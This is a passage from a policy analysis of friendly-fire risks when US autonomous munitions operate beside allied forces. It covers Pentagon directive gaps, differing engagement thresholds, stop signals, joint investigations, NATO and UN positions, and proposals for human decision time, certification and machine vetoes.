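Requiring tests also does not ensure that they happen. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects it surveyed included target recognition. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut funding for DOT&E, its testing office, by two-thirds.

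The ally has no clear right to see the results. The directive requires that "relevant personnel" be able to audit a weapon's technology and data, but doesn't specify whether allied officers qualify. If the ally were buying the munitions, an American process would determine what to disclose to it, but this brigade is only fighting alongside them. In 2023 the Pentagon refused to discuss its review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), though allies may learn more in confidence. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) published his questions to the Pentagon, including whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons stationed in or crossing their territory. His question about preventing friendly fire covered only US servicemembers.

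Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the reviews to be transparent. Publishing them in full could help an enemy deceive the weapon, but the allied brigade mainly needs to know how often the munitions classify its vehicles as hostile, and under what conditions.

The directive requires operators to follow the "applicable" rules of engagement but does not settle whose rules those are in a coalition. With an autonomous weapon, somebody must also turn the rules into settings before launch. Suppose the Americans consider destroying an allied tank four times as harmful as sparing an enemy tank, while the ally considers it 19 times as harmful. The weapon should then attack only if the probability that a tank is hostile exceeds

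4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.80 for the Americans

19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 0.95 for the ally

If the probability is 90 percent, the munition attacks under the American setting and holds fire under the ally's. Both governments may have good reasons for their choice, but the munition will use the American setting by default because Americans load the software.

Halting an attack is also difficult for the ally. If the munitions have a radio link and a supervisor, an American can abort the attack. The directive requires supervised autonomous weapons to let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". For a friendly tank, that means before the first hit. A munition flying at 100 km/h covers about 8 km in five minutes, so a warning that has to go up the ally's chain of command and down the American one may arrive too late. An allied liaison officer next to the American operator could shorten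 the delay to seconds.

A stop signal that the ally could send directly would be faster still, but an enemy might capture or copy it. The June memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system on which US forces depend. An ally is neither, so this wording does not forbid a shared stop signal, although officials worried about interference might be reluctant to build one. If the munitions have no radio link, only their built-in limits can stop them. The directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask an operator for more input if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. This requirement protects the allied brigade as long as the brigade stays outside that area.

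If a munition destroyed an allied tank, each country would probably investigate separately, as Britain and the United States did after the Tornado shootdown in 2003. The directive requires data collection after a weapon enters service but does not provide for a joint inquiry. Investigators would need the munition's recorded images, software version and training data. The Americans would hold all of these, except for any images destroyed with the munition.

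A Senate committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would make more evidence available by requiring autonomous weapons to record their target-selection data and logic, and by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are probably more common than deaths and reveal the same faults. The Arms Control Association's account of the draft does not mention access to these records for allies. Two countries could agree before an operation on which records to preserve, in what format, and how soon to hand them over. In 2003 the British inquiry lost time because it struggled to get American data that British systems could read.

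### What NATO, Britain and the UN talks settle

The Cove compares the American wording with Britain's and NATO's. British military policy from November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and wider British doctrine calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI, revised in July 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

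These phrases are similar enough that allies can endorse one another's policies while still disagreeing about a particular weapon. A British officer could refuse to let the T-72 munitions fly near British troops while an American officer approved the flight, and neither would clearly be violating national policy. NATO's demand for clear responsibility helps after a mistake because it prevents everyone from blaming the software. But several people might share the blame, such as a developer who left the ally's tanks out of the training data, a commander who chose the search area, and an allied official who refused to supply the images. The principle does not determine how to divide responsibility among them or which country should do so.

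Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts certain weapons. A growing number of states want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* called for a binding treaty by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Forty-two states jointly addressed the convention's expert group in September 2025, and governments met again in Geneva in March 2026. But in July 2026 Just Security judged that they had made only modest progress and missed the main goals, largely because they disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is.

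Even a successful treaty might do little to prevent friendly fire, because the talks have focused on protecting civilians. Limits on how long and how widely a weapon may search, or a requirement for human approval, would also protect allied troops. But these rules would bind only the countries that joined, and the treaty alone would not give one ally's testers pictures of another ally's tanks.

### The case against relying on the trigger pull

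CNA (2018) criticised the talks for treating a human decision to fire as a solution to the risks of autonomy. It cited recent American wars, in which people made those decisions. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. During major combat operations in Iraq in 2003, fratricide caused 17 percent of US casualties.

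CNA argues that people exercise control more effectively when they make decisions earlier, during planning, design and testing. From 2009, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan planned its operations more carefully to limit the risk to civilians. For example, it used surveillance to learn what daily life in an area normally looked like before judging whether someone was behaving suspiciously. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent loss of military effectiveness. For the T-72 munitions, similar preparation would include testing them on the ally's tanks and choosing a search area where the ally has no units.

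The evidence convincingly shows that human approval is not enough, but it is weaker support for removing that approval. CNA's casualty figures include cases where people fired by mistake, but not cases where they prevented a mistake by holding fire. The improvement in Afghanistan came from adding better planning to human decisions, so it does not show that planning can replace them. CNA itself calls human judgment essential throughout the process.

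A small extension of the earlier formula shows how the safeguards combine. Let *n* be the number of times a weapon encounters a friendly vehicle, *m* the chance that the machine selects it as a target, and *a* the chance that a person then lets the attack proceed. The expected number of mistaken attacks is

*n* × *m* × *a*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2 percent of 1,000 encounters and a supervisor catches half of the errors, leaving ten mistaken attacks. If better planning keeps the two forces apart and reduces the encounters to 100, there would be one mistaken attack with the supervisor and two without. CNA can therefore be right that planning matters more in this example, even though the supervisor still halves the remaining risk.

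CNA also suggests introducing autonomous weapons first in easier settings, such as air defence and underwater warfare, where it says civilians are rare or easy to identify. This advice may be wrong for allies. Several of the best-documented shootdowns of friendly aircraft happened in air defence, because many coalition aircraft can be flying even when few civilian ones are.

Its comparison with self-driving cars fits allies better, because a weapon that works beside allies has to allow for their mistakes. In an early study, self-driving cars were five times as likely as ordinary cars to be in a crash but were never at fault, because they obeyed the rules of the road but did not allow for bad human drivers. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had likewise followed its rules, which made too little allowance for a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

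### A person for every target

The best argument for a human decision on each target is that a person can use information that nobody thought to give the machine. An operator who has just heard that an allied column took a wrong turn can hold fire, even though the munition's map still shows no friendly forces in the area. A person can also refuse a second shot after seeing the first go wrong, and can explain the decision to investigators.

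Critics reply that the person may lack the time or the information to disagree with the machine, and Hawley's work on Patriot supports them. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepts much of this criticism and wants Congress to require a minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems facing urgent threats would be exempt.

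Five seconds would have made little difference in most of the cases where people approved the shot. The crews that fired on the Tornado and on the *Gettysburg*'s own jets probably had a minute or more, but they had bad information, which a few more seconds would not have corrected. The rule might have saved White if he was killed by an unintended automatic launch, but the exemption for urgent defence would probably have exempted the battery. The proposal is more relevant to attack drones, whose operators might otherwise have no decision to make.

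Another objection is that a human decision requires a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. ARI considers jamming the strongest military argument for autonomy. An army could let weapons attack on their own deep behind enemy lines but require a link wherever allied units might be.

### Certification before purchase

ARI also proposes a certification that would require developers to demonstrate robustness, human oversight and the ability to explain results, among other things. A standard document would list the tests, representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. ARI's example is a model trained on overhead images of Houston that would perform poorly on images of Germany or Russia, perhaps without the operator noticing.

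This could help allies more than any general phrase about human judgment. If the document listed each partner's vehicles and the error rate for each, the allied brigade could see whether anyone had tested the munitions on its tanks, and a missing error rate would be a useful warning.

The main weakness of certification is that it applies to a particular version of a weapon under particular conditions. A software update, a new coat of camouflage or a new coalition partner can make the results out of date. CNA expects traditional testing to be unsuitable for systems that change and adapt over time. Certification before the contract may also come before soldiers have tried the weapon and found problems that its designers missed. The directive partly meets these objections by requiring new tests after changes and proof that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon to correct unintended behaviour.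 The Senate committee's draft would write the existing review into law and add testing criteria. Making certificates lapse whenever the software or the coalition changed would be safer for allies, but certification would take longer and cost more.

### Machines that check what people miss

Autonomy could also reduce friendly fire. CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people. If autonomous weapons do so less often, using them might count as a "feasible precaution" under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. That article protects civilians, so it would not create the same duty towards allied troops, but the reasoning applies equally to them.

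The documented cases give this argument some support. In 1994 a fighter pilot received a brief encrypted reply from a friendly helicopter and fired anyway. In 2024, by Eyer's account, an operator on the *Gettysburg* had received a positive Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the captain still fired. A machine could compare every reply, position report and flight schedule within a second, and hold fire if any of them identified the target as friendly.

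But a machine can check only the data it receives. The automatic block on the *Gettysburg* failed because of faulty IFF, and the Tornado and the Reaper near the *Hessen* probably gave no IFF reply to check. A machine also needs a rule for conflicting data. If one friendly report always prevents a shot, it will also protect an enemy who can forge that report and an enemy aircraft that has been given a friend's label by mistake.

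These cases support letting a machine veto a person's shot more than they support letting it fire alone. In the formula, an independent veto adds another factor smaller than one, while removing the person raises *a* to one. If a supervisor misses half of the machine's errors and an independent identity check misses a fifth of those that remain, a tenth get through, compared with a fifth without the supervisor. The benefit depends on the two checks using different evidence, so in a coalition the identity check must have access to the ally's schedules, positions and identification codes.
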